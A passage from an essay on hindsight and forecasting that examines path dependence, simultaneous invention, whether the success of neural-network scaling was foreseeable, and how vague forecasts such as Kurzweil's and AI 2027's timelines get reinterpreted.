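Real buyers do care about quality, so the model shows only what could happen. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew that layout, and typists learned it because offices had those typewriters. On David's account, QWERTY stayed dominant even after August Dvorak introduced a better layout in the 1930s. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. They criticized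 the design of a famous Navy test that favored it and pointed to a 1956 government test that found little reason to retrain typists.

If they are right, the story that an inferior keyboard became the standard is itself an example of the narrative fallacy. QWERTY's early lead could still explain why it beat layouts that were about as good, but its success would no longer show that a historical accident had left everyone with a bad technology.

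Electric power in Japan is a cleaner example. In the 1890s a Tokyo company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and an Osaka company bought American ones that ran at 60. Eastern Japan still uses 50 and western Japan 60. Someone who knew only Tokyo's history might find good technical reasons for 50, but Osaka runs equally well on 60.

### The case for near-inevitability

The strongest evidence on the other side is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell's patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's notice of a similar invention both reached the American patent office on February 14, 1876. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If several people reach the same idea within a short time, the idea probably depended less on any one of them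 than on the knowledge and tools they shared.

Long lists of simultaneous inventions do not show that those inventions were inevitable. Suppose that, for each invention within reach in a given decade, an average of one person succeeds independently, and the number varies by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts, 37% of these inventions would have no inventor in that decade, 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. Historians can study only the inventions that somebody made, and about 42% of those would have had more than one inventor, even though each invention had a 37% chance of not being made that decade.

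Over two decades at the same rate, the chance that nobody succeeds falls to about 14%, and over three to 5%. The claim that somebody would have invented it can therefore be nearly certain over thirty years but quite doubtful over ten. The calculation assumes that inventors work independently, which is rarely entirely true. Rivals read the same journals and hear rumors about one another, and one person's success encourages others to try, so a list of duplicate inventions may overstate how many people would have succeeded alone.

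Path dependence and simultaneous invention are compatible because they usually concern different aspects of a technology's history. Japan was very likely to get electric power in the 1890s, when companies in several countries were selling the equipment, but it was much less certain which frequency each region would use. If Bell had not invented the telephone, another inventor would probably have done so within a few years, but a different company might have dominated the business. People who argue over whether a technology was inevitable should first say whether they mean the general idea, a particular design, a company's success or the date.

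### Which claims can be tested

The claim that everyone could see a technology would win is among the easier ones to check. Letters, patent filings and investment decisions from the time show what informed people expected, though records of rejected proposals are more easily lost than records of accepted ones. A single famous skeptic or prophet proves little, because a large enough field will contain both. Historians can look instead at what established companies spent money on, since those companies had a stake in the outcome and did not yet know it.

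The best evidence that somebody else would soon have made an invention is how far rivals had gotten when the winner succeeded. A working prototype in another laboratory is much stronger evidence than a vague sketch. It also matters whether that laboratory already knew of the winner's work. If the rivals were a few weeks behind, a historian can say with some confidence that the invention would have been only slightly delayed without the winner. If nobody else was working on the problem, the length of the delay is mostly a guess.

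Showing that a technology won because it was better requires comparing places that made different choices. The best comparisons are between places where local conditions had little to do with the choice, as with the generators in Japan. If every country adopts the same technology without copying its neighbors, the technology's quality is a likely explanation. If each region keeps whatever it happened to buy first, an early lead probably mattered more. Countries have often copied one another, though, and in that case twenty countries adopting a technology may provide little more evidence of its quality than one.

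When a question about what would have happened depends on one person's intentions, documents can sometimes settle it. Historians have used German records to study when it became too late for Britain and France to deter Hitler from war. Similarly, a company's board minutes might show that it would have dropped a product if one more test had failed, but they cannot show whether a competitor would have picked it up.

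The broadest claims are the hardest to test because nobody can rerun the nineteenth century without coal, or the past seventy years of computing with more money for neural networks. Simulations can generate thousands of alternative histories and count how often something like the real one appears. But the count depends on the programmer's rules, and a programmer who knows how history turned out may have adjusted them until the real outcome looked likely.

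## Was the success of neural network scaling obvious?

Researchers left a good written record of what they expected from scaling neural networks. Much of the argument over that record concerns GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could translate or do arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

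In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls that most readers at first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. He writes that half a year later, researchers were saying they had predicted the result all along and it was very obvious, and that by 2022 they were calling it mere engineering. Gwern had made a similar complaint in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), where he asked people who were still sure that human-level AI was far off whether they had predicted in writing anything like GPT-3.

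This looks like hindsight bias, but Gwern does not name anyone who said both things, and different people may have said them. To show the bias, he would need the same person's opinion from before and after scaling succeeded.

The claim that everyone knew scaling would work is easier to check when split into steps:

1. A neural network's error falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power grow.
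2. Lower error brings useful abilities.
3. Companies will pay for the chips that further growth needs.
4. An informed observer should therefore have expected today's systems.

All four steps concern foreseeability. Scaling may have been bound to work even if nobody could have known it.

### How smoothly error falls

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained several simple programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The programs kept improving as the training text grew toward a billion words. Baidu researchers later found the same tendency in much larger experiments. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years' worth of time on graphics processors. In each area the error followed a power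 law:

error = *a* × (amount of training data)^*b*

The exponent *b* is negative and sets how fast the error falls as data increases. For translation it was about −0.128, so ten times as much data lowered the error by about 25%. Existing theory mostly gave −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 the same increase in data would have lowered the error by 68%.

Hestness and colleagues wrote that people in the field already widely believed that more data and larger models should improve accuracy, which is good evidence that the general idea was ordinary by 2017. But they also wrote that the field had not settled whether power laws held in most areas. It was Hestness and colleagues who saw a power law in Banko and Brill's results, sixteen years after those results appeared. Another group had described the gains from more image data as logarithmic, also in 2017. A power law and a logarithmic curve can look alike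 over the measured range and diverge beyond it, so even researchers who had the right graphs could disagree about how to extend them.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the clearest forecast before GPT-3. They measured *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided computing power well between model size and training data, each tenfold increase in computing power lowered the loss by about 11%. They saw no deviation from this trend and wrote that "larger models will continue to perform better".

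However, Kaplan and colleagues also found that their equations contradicted one another at larger scales. They expected the laws to break down at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. They suggested that language models of this kind might reach their best possible performance there. According to Gwern, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The leading paper on scaling put a possible ceiling at less than three times the computation GPT-3 used, though they warned that their estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

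"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in 2020, recommended putting most of any increase in computing power into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that this advice was wrong and that developers had been using far too little data for the size of their models.

The smooth curves did hold beyond GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used up to 10,000 times less computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results. By 2023, then, it could rely on the first step for its own models, but in 2020 even a sympathetic reader could doubt it. Gwern admits that GPT-3 surprised him, because several earlier models had led him to think that the curves had begun to bend.

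### What lower error brings

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss made models better at useful language tasks. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which inventions caused the growth.

Gwern gives an example of an ability that barely affects a model's loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that knows nothing about names and gender has to guess between "he" and "she". If it treats them as equally likely, the guess adds one bit to the loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. That is easy to miss in an average, but any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun.

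A forecaster could therefore predict the loss correctly and still not know what the model would be able to do. Gwern used the published formula to estimate that a thousand times more computing power would lower GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. He wrote that he didn't know what abilities this would bring and knew of nobody who did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would say publicly which abilities models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

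Defenders of trend lines replied in 2021 that scores on many individual tests also rise fairly smoothly. One of them calculated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend on a standard test of text prediction, so someone who followed the tests could have expected a better model around that time. But the same defender could not name anyone who had predicted in 2018 that a model of roughly GPT-3's size would learn new tasks from a few examples.

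### Whether money and chips would follow

A trend in computing power could be a reason to expect progress to stop. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people extrapolated this trend and calculated that a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. They concluded that the growth had to end before then, and that funding for AI might collapse if human-level AI had not arrived. The arithmetic was reasonable, but later estimates of the doubling time were six to ten months, so the growth was affordable for longer.

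Gwern made a similar calculation, which he called irresponsible. He estimated that matching people at predicting text might take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, which would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020. If costs kept halving every 16 months, the price would fall to about $1 billion in 2038. Someone who accepted everything he wrote about smooth curves could still have expected human-level text prediction to be nearly two decades away.

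He also doubted that companies would compete to build larger models. In 2020 he wrote that scaling was so unpopular that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organizations' research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He thought that Google's two AI laboratories had the money, chips and staff but lacked the conviction. By late October 2020 nobody had announced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, which seemed to support him. Elsewhere he asked whether GPT-3 would start such a race, and in October 2025 he added a note there answering "Roughly, yes."

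Gwern's 2022 forecast contains a similar error. He expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. ChatGPT appeared that November, and its popularity pushed those companies to release their own chatbots. Gwern later marked this as his most important wrong prediction, but added that he doesn't feel bad about it because such moments are impossible to predict. That may be too generous to himself, since he could have given some probability to a popular product without knowing which one it would be. Readers can judge this only because he left the original forecast in place and labeled his later notes.

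### What researchers said when someone asked them

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared their answers with what had happened since. Six milestones came before the date by which the experts had given them a 50% chance, and six came after. The experts correctly predicted that AI would write a high-school history essay in 2023.

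Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different experts. Here are some of the median answers, along with Alexander's dates for when AI first succeeded.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
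| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The experts surveyed in 2022 predicted that AI would reach the poker and programming milestones in the future, although it had already reached them. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

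Alexander suspects that the experts tended to give similar waiting times whenever someone asked. An expert who always says "about six years" will look prescient if the event happens six years later and badly wrong if it happens one year later. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if the experts had given the same waiting time in both.

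Small changes in wording also produced large differences in the forecasts. In 2016 the median date for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question was about automating every occupation. A 2016 participant could truthfully say the group got the essay date right, but that question was about when it would happen, not whether scaling would make it possible.

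The NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), included direct questions about scaling. Its 327 respondents, about 5% of those eligible, had each written at least two recent papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT.

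Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing methods, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, which was the largest gap in the survey. The survey also found that 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, while the average guess was 58%.

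The 17% does not mean that the other 83% expected scaling to fail, because the statement covered "any important" problem, and 57% of respondents thought that recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence. The sample was also mostly academic and disproportionately American. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody in the field knew how far scaling would go.

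The guesses about colleagues suggest another source for that idea. People who had heard a lot about larger models may have wrongly thought at the time that most colleagues shared the enthusiasm, and may now remember that impression accurately. But the 47% is weak evidence of what respondents thought, because their guesses varied widely and random guesses would also average about 50%. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses were no more accurate than the rest.

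### Whether an informed observer could have known

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls saying in a 2009 conversation that human-level AI might plausibly take thousands of years. He now thinks he should have seriously considered a much shorter wait. But he writes that even with hindsight, he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened.

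In a 2022 comment that appears in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), one commenter recalls thinking that the idea that enough computing power would produce human-level AI was one of the "stupidest theses" he had ever heard. He had assumed that people would also need centuries of research to learn what to do with the computers. He now sees more truth in the idea, but notes that new designs mattered too.

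Several readers of Aaronson's 2023 post agreed that they had not foreseen the success of scaling. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of 2010 had made such progress look impossible with any method in sight. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher, wrote that in 2010, 2016 and 2019 he had not seen the boom coming. These are recollections too, but they are unflattering, so a wish to look clever is unlikely to explain them.

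*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern's draft for a 2019 newsletter, explains why good evidence came so late. A neural network relies on data and computing power to find patterns that other programs get from their designers. While both were scarce, the other programs worked better, so neural networks attracted little money. Without money, researchers could not run the many failed experiments needed to find out what worked. A small team could not overcome this lack of funding until ordinary graphics processors became cheap enough.

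As a graduate student around 1981, Peter Norvig, who later directed research at Google, built a neural network from scratch with his classmates. It solved some toy problems, but they gave up when it still had not learned a real one after about two days. Gwern estimates that a graphics processor from 2020 could do the same calculation in about a millisecond. The students drew a sensible conclusion from their experiment, but it provided almost no evidence about large networks.

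In the 2019 draft, Gwern asks whether the skeptics had been "wrong, or just unlucky" and what graph they should have believed. His 2020 essay is less careful. It calls the progress easy to predict "if you listened to the right people", such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1998 that affordable computers would match the human brain in the 2020s. That forecast was impressive, but it was about hardware, and nobody in 1998 could tell that Moravec was one of the right people. Gwern himself was highly skeptical of such forecasts in 2004.

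What an observer could have known also depends on the year. In 2009 there was no graph of the kind Gwern asked for. By the end of 2017 there were smooth curves in several areas, and by early 2020 there was a formula for language models. Even in 2020, an observer still had to combine the probabilities of several steps. Suppose she was 90% sure that error would keep falling smoothly. If it did, she gave a 60% chance that this would bring broadly useful abilities, and if that happened too, a 50% chance that companies would pay for much larger models. She should then have put about 27% on all three happening, even though none of her estimates was below 50%. After all three have happened, each looks certain, and it is easy to forget that the outcome depended on all of them.

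Aaronson thinks he demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and none from those who expected things to stay much the same. This is a more modest regret than believing he should have known. His description of his uncertainty in 2009 could have corrected the mistake. He said it was "in the exponent", meaning he was unsure even how many zeros the number of years had. Suppose someone spreads her belief evenly over the powers of ten from 1 to 10,000 years. She gives a 25% chance to a wait of one to ten years, the same as to a wait of 1,000 to 10,000. If she sets the lower limit at ten years instead, she gives a 10% chance to a wait of 10 to 20 years. These numbers depend heavily on the limits she chooses and aren't evidence about neural networks, but they show that real ignorance was not a reason to ignore short waits.

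### How to judge a claim of early belief

Some people did expect scaling to work, and they can support this with evidence of very different quality.

Published text is the best evidence of a past forecast, provided that the date is certain and the forecast is specific. Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and predicted how the loss would change as models grew. Several of them also worked on GPT-3, so they may have known more than they published. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is well dated but less specific. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He forecast which kind of research would win but gave no date or size for any system. Gwern's essays are harder to date because he has kept adding to them, though he dates some of the additions.

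The next kind of evidence is where people put their **money and careers**, which is hard to fake afterward. Gwern advises paying more attention to what people do than to what they say. He points out that although people called scaling obvious, hardly anyone outside OpenAI and a few other companies was doing it. But a bet doesn't show how confident the bettor was. The computing power for GPT-3 cost very roughly $5 million. If success would have been worth $100 million to OpenAI, the project was worth trying at anything above a 5% chance. Gwern also argues that OpenAI had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

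A private document described later is weaker evidence. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has said that he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in about 2017, while at OpenAI. He is very likely telling the truth, since he guided the work of Kaplan and colleagues, and people who disagreed with him on other matters credited him with predicting that scaling would succeed. But outsiders who hear about a memo cannot check how confident the author was or what other predictions it contained, and they rarely hear about memos that turned out to be wrong.

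Recollection alone is the weakest evidence of foresight. Aaronson remembers thinking in 2014 that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed that the experts had some good reason for not trying. Even if his memory is exact, he did not assign the idea a probability or act on it. He does not claim credit for it, but someone less candid could easily turn such a memory into a claim to have known.

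In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about who deserved credit for predicting the success of scaling. Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He had left theoretical work for practical machine learning and had made money by betting that investment in AI would grow. Yudkowsky answered that people who say they were not surprised should have said so beforehand, ideally in public, because afterward somebody can always find a graph with a straight line on it. Yudkowsky himself later told Aaronson that he had not predicted the success of pure scaling.

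Christiano wanted his and Yudkowsky's forecasts on record so that they would not both look back in five years and see the same events as support for their own views. They chose to forecast whether an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano eventually put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. It does not settle who had the better view of GPT-3, because neither had made a comparable numerical forecast about it in advance.

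### Whether scaling was always going to stall

People can also exaggerate how predictable a failure was. Aaronson reported in 2023 that many of his academic colleagues were confident that language models would soon level off as developers ran out of internet text. Gwern himself warned in 2022 that scaling might disappoint within two years. If progress had stopped then, critics could have cited the text shortage and the ceiling in the 2020 paper, and the stall would have seemed inevitable.

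Hestness and colleagues expected every scaling curve to reach a point where no further improvement was possible, because language and images contain some randomness that no model can predict. A forecast that scaling will eventually stall is therefore safe, but it is useful only if it includes a date and a measure of progress.

The stall has not happened so far. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano had at first given less than a 4% chance of happening by the end of that year.

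Since about 2024, though, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each problem. Both use a great deal of computing power, so they fit the broad idea of scaling, but they involve more than making GPT-3 larger and training it on more text. A skeptic who said in 2023 that training on internet text would bring smaller gains may have been right about that method but wrong about the pace of progress.

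## Vague forecasts and how they are reinterpreted

Suppose the skeptic of 2023 wrote only "scaling will soon hit a wall." He can look up the sentence, so he can't misremember it. But he can later decide that "a wall" meant smaller gains from internet text, while a critic decides that it meant an end to progress. Comparing his memory with his note won't reveal this reinterpretation, because the words are the same.

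Forecasters who reinterpret a vague forecast to fit the outcome may be sincere, since people probably reconstruct a forgotten meaning much as they reconstruct a forgotten number. Rereading the forecast can correct their memory if they wrote "20%", but not if they wrote "soon", because the word doesn't specify a date.

### Five words and thirty-two meanings

In an invented example, a consultant tells a software company in 2023 that "AI could soon replace programmers." Three years later, AI writes 80% of the company's code. The company employs as many programmers as before, but they now spend most of their time directing the AI and checking its work. The table shows how these facts can make the forecast right or wrong.

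| What the sentence leaves open | Reading that makes it right | Reading that makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The date ("soon") | Three years is soon | A client in 2023 would have understood a year |
| The meaning of "replace" | AI does most of what programmers used to do | AI takes programmers' jobs |
| The threshold (how many programmers?) | One company is enough | It has to happen at most companies |
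| The probability ("could") | The consultant claimed only that it was possible | Nobody pays for a warning about something unlikely |
| Any conditions | She assumed that the company wanted to cut staff | She never mentioned that assumption |

Each of the forecast's five parts can be read in two ways, which gives 32 versions. The consultant and her critics can quote the forecast accurately and still choose different versions. The word "could" protects her most, because it means the forecast would not have been proved wrong even if AI had written no code.

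### What "a serious possibility" meant

In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility." A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65–35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had understood them to be much lower. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

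The attack never came, which should have troubled a colleague who had thought it 80% likely more than one who had thought it 20% likely, but both had endorsed the same sentence.

Kent also describes an officer briefing his superiors on aerial photographs. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. He adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, a judgment about something already true or false. Finally, he says it is "possible" that the country will turn the field into a base for long-range bombers, which depends on a decision its leaders may not have made. Kent wanted to give phrases like "almost certainly" fixed odds and keep "possible" for cases where nobody could estimate the odds. In his scheme, "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side.

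His colleagues did not adopt the scheme, but Wark's survey of intelligence staff, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supports his complaint. The respondents generally agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed a good deal about other expressions. Context can also change what a phrase means. Windschitl (2003) notes that "quite unlikely" might suggest 5% to one person and 20% to another. If an attack is worth guarding against once its probability reaches 10%, only the second person would guard against it.

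American intelligence agencies now have an official scale of seven phrases, in which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers interpret the phrases as intended. In one experiment, readers' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time on average when they saw only the phrases, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase. Letting readers click through to the full table, or point at a phrase to see its range, helped much less.

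A vague phrase also makes a forecaster's calibration impossible to check. Suppose she calls 40 events "likely" and 24 of them happen. She was perfectly calibrated if "likely" meant 60%, but overconfident if it meant 80%, since about 32 should then have happened. Because she never gave a number, she can decide after counting that she meant 60%.

AI companies also make vague forecasts. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI systems by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that "we expect" sounds like a probability above 50%, but that some of the company's other statements sound different. Parts of the prediction would also be hard to judge from public evidence, especially if a company kept its most powerful systems to itself.

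### Redefining one's own words

Researchers had repeatedly found that people judge probabilities in nearly the same way whether they use words or numbers. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, looked for a difference in accounting, where people often want to reach a particular answer. He predicted that they would justify an optimistic phrase while keeping the option of redefining it if things went badly, and that a number would give them less room to do this.

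A manager might write that her company is "unlikely" to lose a lawsuit. If the company loses, she can say that "unlikely" meant about one in three. If she had written 5%, she would have to argue that a one-in-twenty event had happened.

Piercey's experiment supported the predictions, and he concludes that people can "word-smith" a phrase to justify the conclusion they prefer. Because this was one experiment in one profession, it gives little indication of how large the effect is among people forecasting wars or technology. It does suggest that the earlier studies found so little difference between words and numbers because a vague phrase is an advantage mainly when its author has something to lose.

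### Excuses that are sometimes valid

Forecasters can find ways to explain a failure even when their forecast was precise. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock catalogued "belief-system defenses", the arguments experts use to protect a theory after an event has contradicted it. He found that experts who had been confident and wrong relied on them most. Some of these arguments are sound in the right circumstances, which makes them hard to dismiss.

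A forecaster whose prediction failed may claim to have been almost right. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. An analyst who had predicted independence could fairly say that it nearly happened, and the close vote counts against anyone who had called the idea absurd. But a near miss is a better excuse for someone who gave independence a 55% chance than for someone who gave it 95%. The analyst should also ask whether she would have admitted to being almost wrong if independence had won by the same margin.

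The defense "I was wrong only about the timing" is reasonable if the date was incidental to the claim and the forecaster now sets a new deadline. It is weak if the date was essential, as it was for an investor who sold her shares in an airline because it was forecast to fail soon. Without a deadline, even an unlikely forecast can come true if enough time passes. An airline with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 64% chance of failing within twenty years.

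People who make conditional forecasts can fairly say that *the conditions were not met*. When an economist predicts that prices will rise if the central bank cuts interest rates, and the bank does not cut them, her forecast is untested and counts as neither a failure nor a success. The defense works only if she stated the condition beforehand and other people can check whether it was met.

Forecasters can reasonably say that nobody could have foreseen a shock if it came from outside anything they claimed to understand. An airline analyst who gave no warning of the Covid-19 pandemic may still have read the airline's accounts correctly. However, an analyst who gives each of 100 airlines a 95% chance of survival is claiming that only about five will fail from any cause, including causes she hasn't thought of. If she repeatedly has to blame shocks for more failures than that, she was too confident.

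A vague forecast is easy to defend after it seems to have failed. A forecaster who gave no date can always claim to have been early, and one who listed no conditions can claim that some necessary condition was not met.

### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later graded 147 of these predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or "essentially correct." The second label covered 12 predictions and meant, according to Luu's review of futurists' records, that they were off by a year or two.

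Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, got a very different result. He divided the same chapter into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of the grades given by his nine direct volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through another website, the figures were 30% and 57%.

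Part of the gap comes from how predictions are counted. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which makes one success out of two. Someone who treats them as a single prediction would count one failure. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because if three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, the same mistake is counted four times.

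But most of the disagreement must be over whether particular predictions came true, not how they were counted. If Kurzweil's 127 successes were all real and all 25 extra predictions had failed, he would still score 74%. Counting his 12 late successes as failures would lower his own figure only to 78%.

A forecaster's score depends heavily on how much of a prediction has to be right. A reader who required every part to be basically right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, while Armstrong's more lenient rule had given more than 50%. Suppose each prediction has three independent parts, and each part has a 70% chance of coming true. The same forecaster would score about 70% if the parts were graded separately, 34% if all three had to be right, and 78% if two were enough.

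Kurzweil's wording also leaves room for different interpretations. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil treated a technology as "common" if people could buy it, whereas most readers would expect to see it around them. Another suggested that volunteers might mark a prediction false because they hadn't heard of a new product. Kurzweil could reasonably make that objection, but it would have to apply to dozens of predictions to justify his figure.

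His predictions for 2019 show how wording affects agreement. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of them, and more than half of the gradings were false or weakly false. Every volunteer who graded the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes called it false. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue." People can easily check what a phone call looks like, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as "rarely" and as "an issue."

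Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. The judgment about his self-assessment is well supported, since his figure of 86% is far above what either group of volunteers found. It is harder to establish that he was an acceptable forecaster. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many such predictions an ordinary well-informed person would have gotten right in 1999.

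### What the authors of AI 2027 predicted

Even a very specific forecast can cause a dispute over what it meant. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of the next few years of AI almost month by month. In the story, AI systems surpass people at all tasks during 2027, and many readers took this as a forecast that it would happen that year.

The authors had meant that 2027 was their *modal* year, the single most likely one. The *median* is the date by which someone gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 50% to later years or never, with no later year above 10%. Her modal year is 2027 and her median is the end of 2028, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

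The record from April 2025 supports the authors. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario."

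*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, forecast the arrival of the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding work of a company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, and a group of professional forecasters had a median of 2033.

But readers had to look for this. The title contained only one year, and the foreword to the printable edition gave neither a modal nor a median year. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the website explaining the difference. Someone who had followed Kokotajlo's earlier statements might also have correctly remembered a median of 2027, which he held from late 2022 until early 2025.

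In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. A *Guardian* story, which also appeared in the *Irish Examiner* as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said he had "rolled back his timeline." The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the forecasters had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027, and that the articles had compared their old modal year with new medians. Here are their medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task.

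| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that both forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's had moved about two and a half years from the middle of 2028, though it looks like nearly four if measured from 2027. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. It also wrote to each publication, according to a comment under the clarification. Only one replied, and it denied any error.

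The published medians and intervals limit the authors' ability to claim success whenever AGI arrives, because they show roughly how much probability the authors gave to each period. A critic could object that setting the story in 2027 while giving later medians allows such a claim, but that would be true if they had published only the story. AGI arriving in 2027 would not prove that they had known the date, nor would its arrival in 2031 show that they had ruled that year out.

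The story's detail probably contributed to the misunderstanding. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors tried to choose the most likely option for the main developments, but that many specific details were unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story. Readers may take the precision of a month-by-month account as a sign of confidence.

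The conditions on a forecast need the same care. Lifland and Jurkovic stated theirs in advance, assuming no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. Outsiders could check most of these. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its forecasts conditional on AI developers "going as fast as is technically feasible." That is harder to check, because if the predicted event comes late, someone can always argue that developers could have gone faster.

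### The case for being vague

A vague forecast can be an honest report of a rough judgment. A forecaster who has thought about a question for ten minutes may have no reason to prefer 20% to 30%, and writing "23%" would suggest a calculation she never made. Kent's colleagues who resisted his scheme similarly worried that numbers would make rough judgments look more exact than they were. Words can also convey information that a single number leaves out, such as how much evidence there is or how surprised the speaker would be to learn she was wrong.

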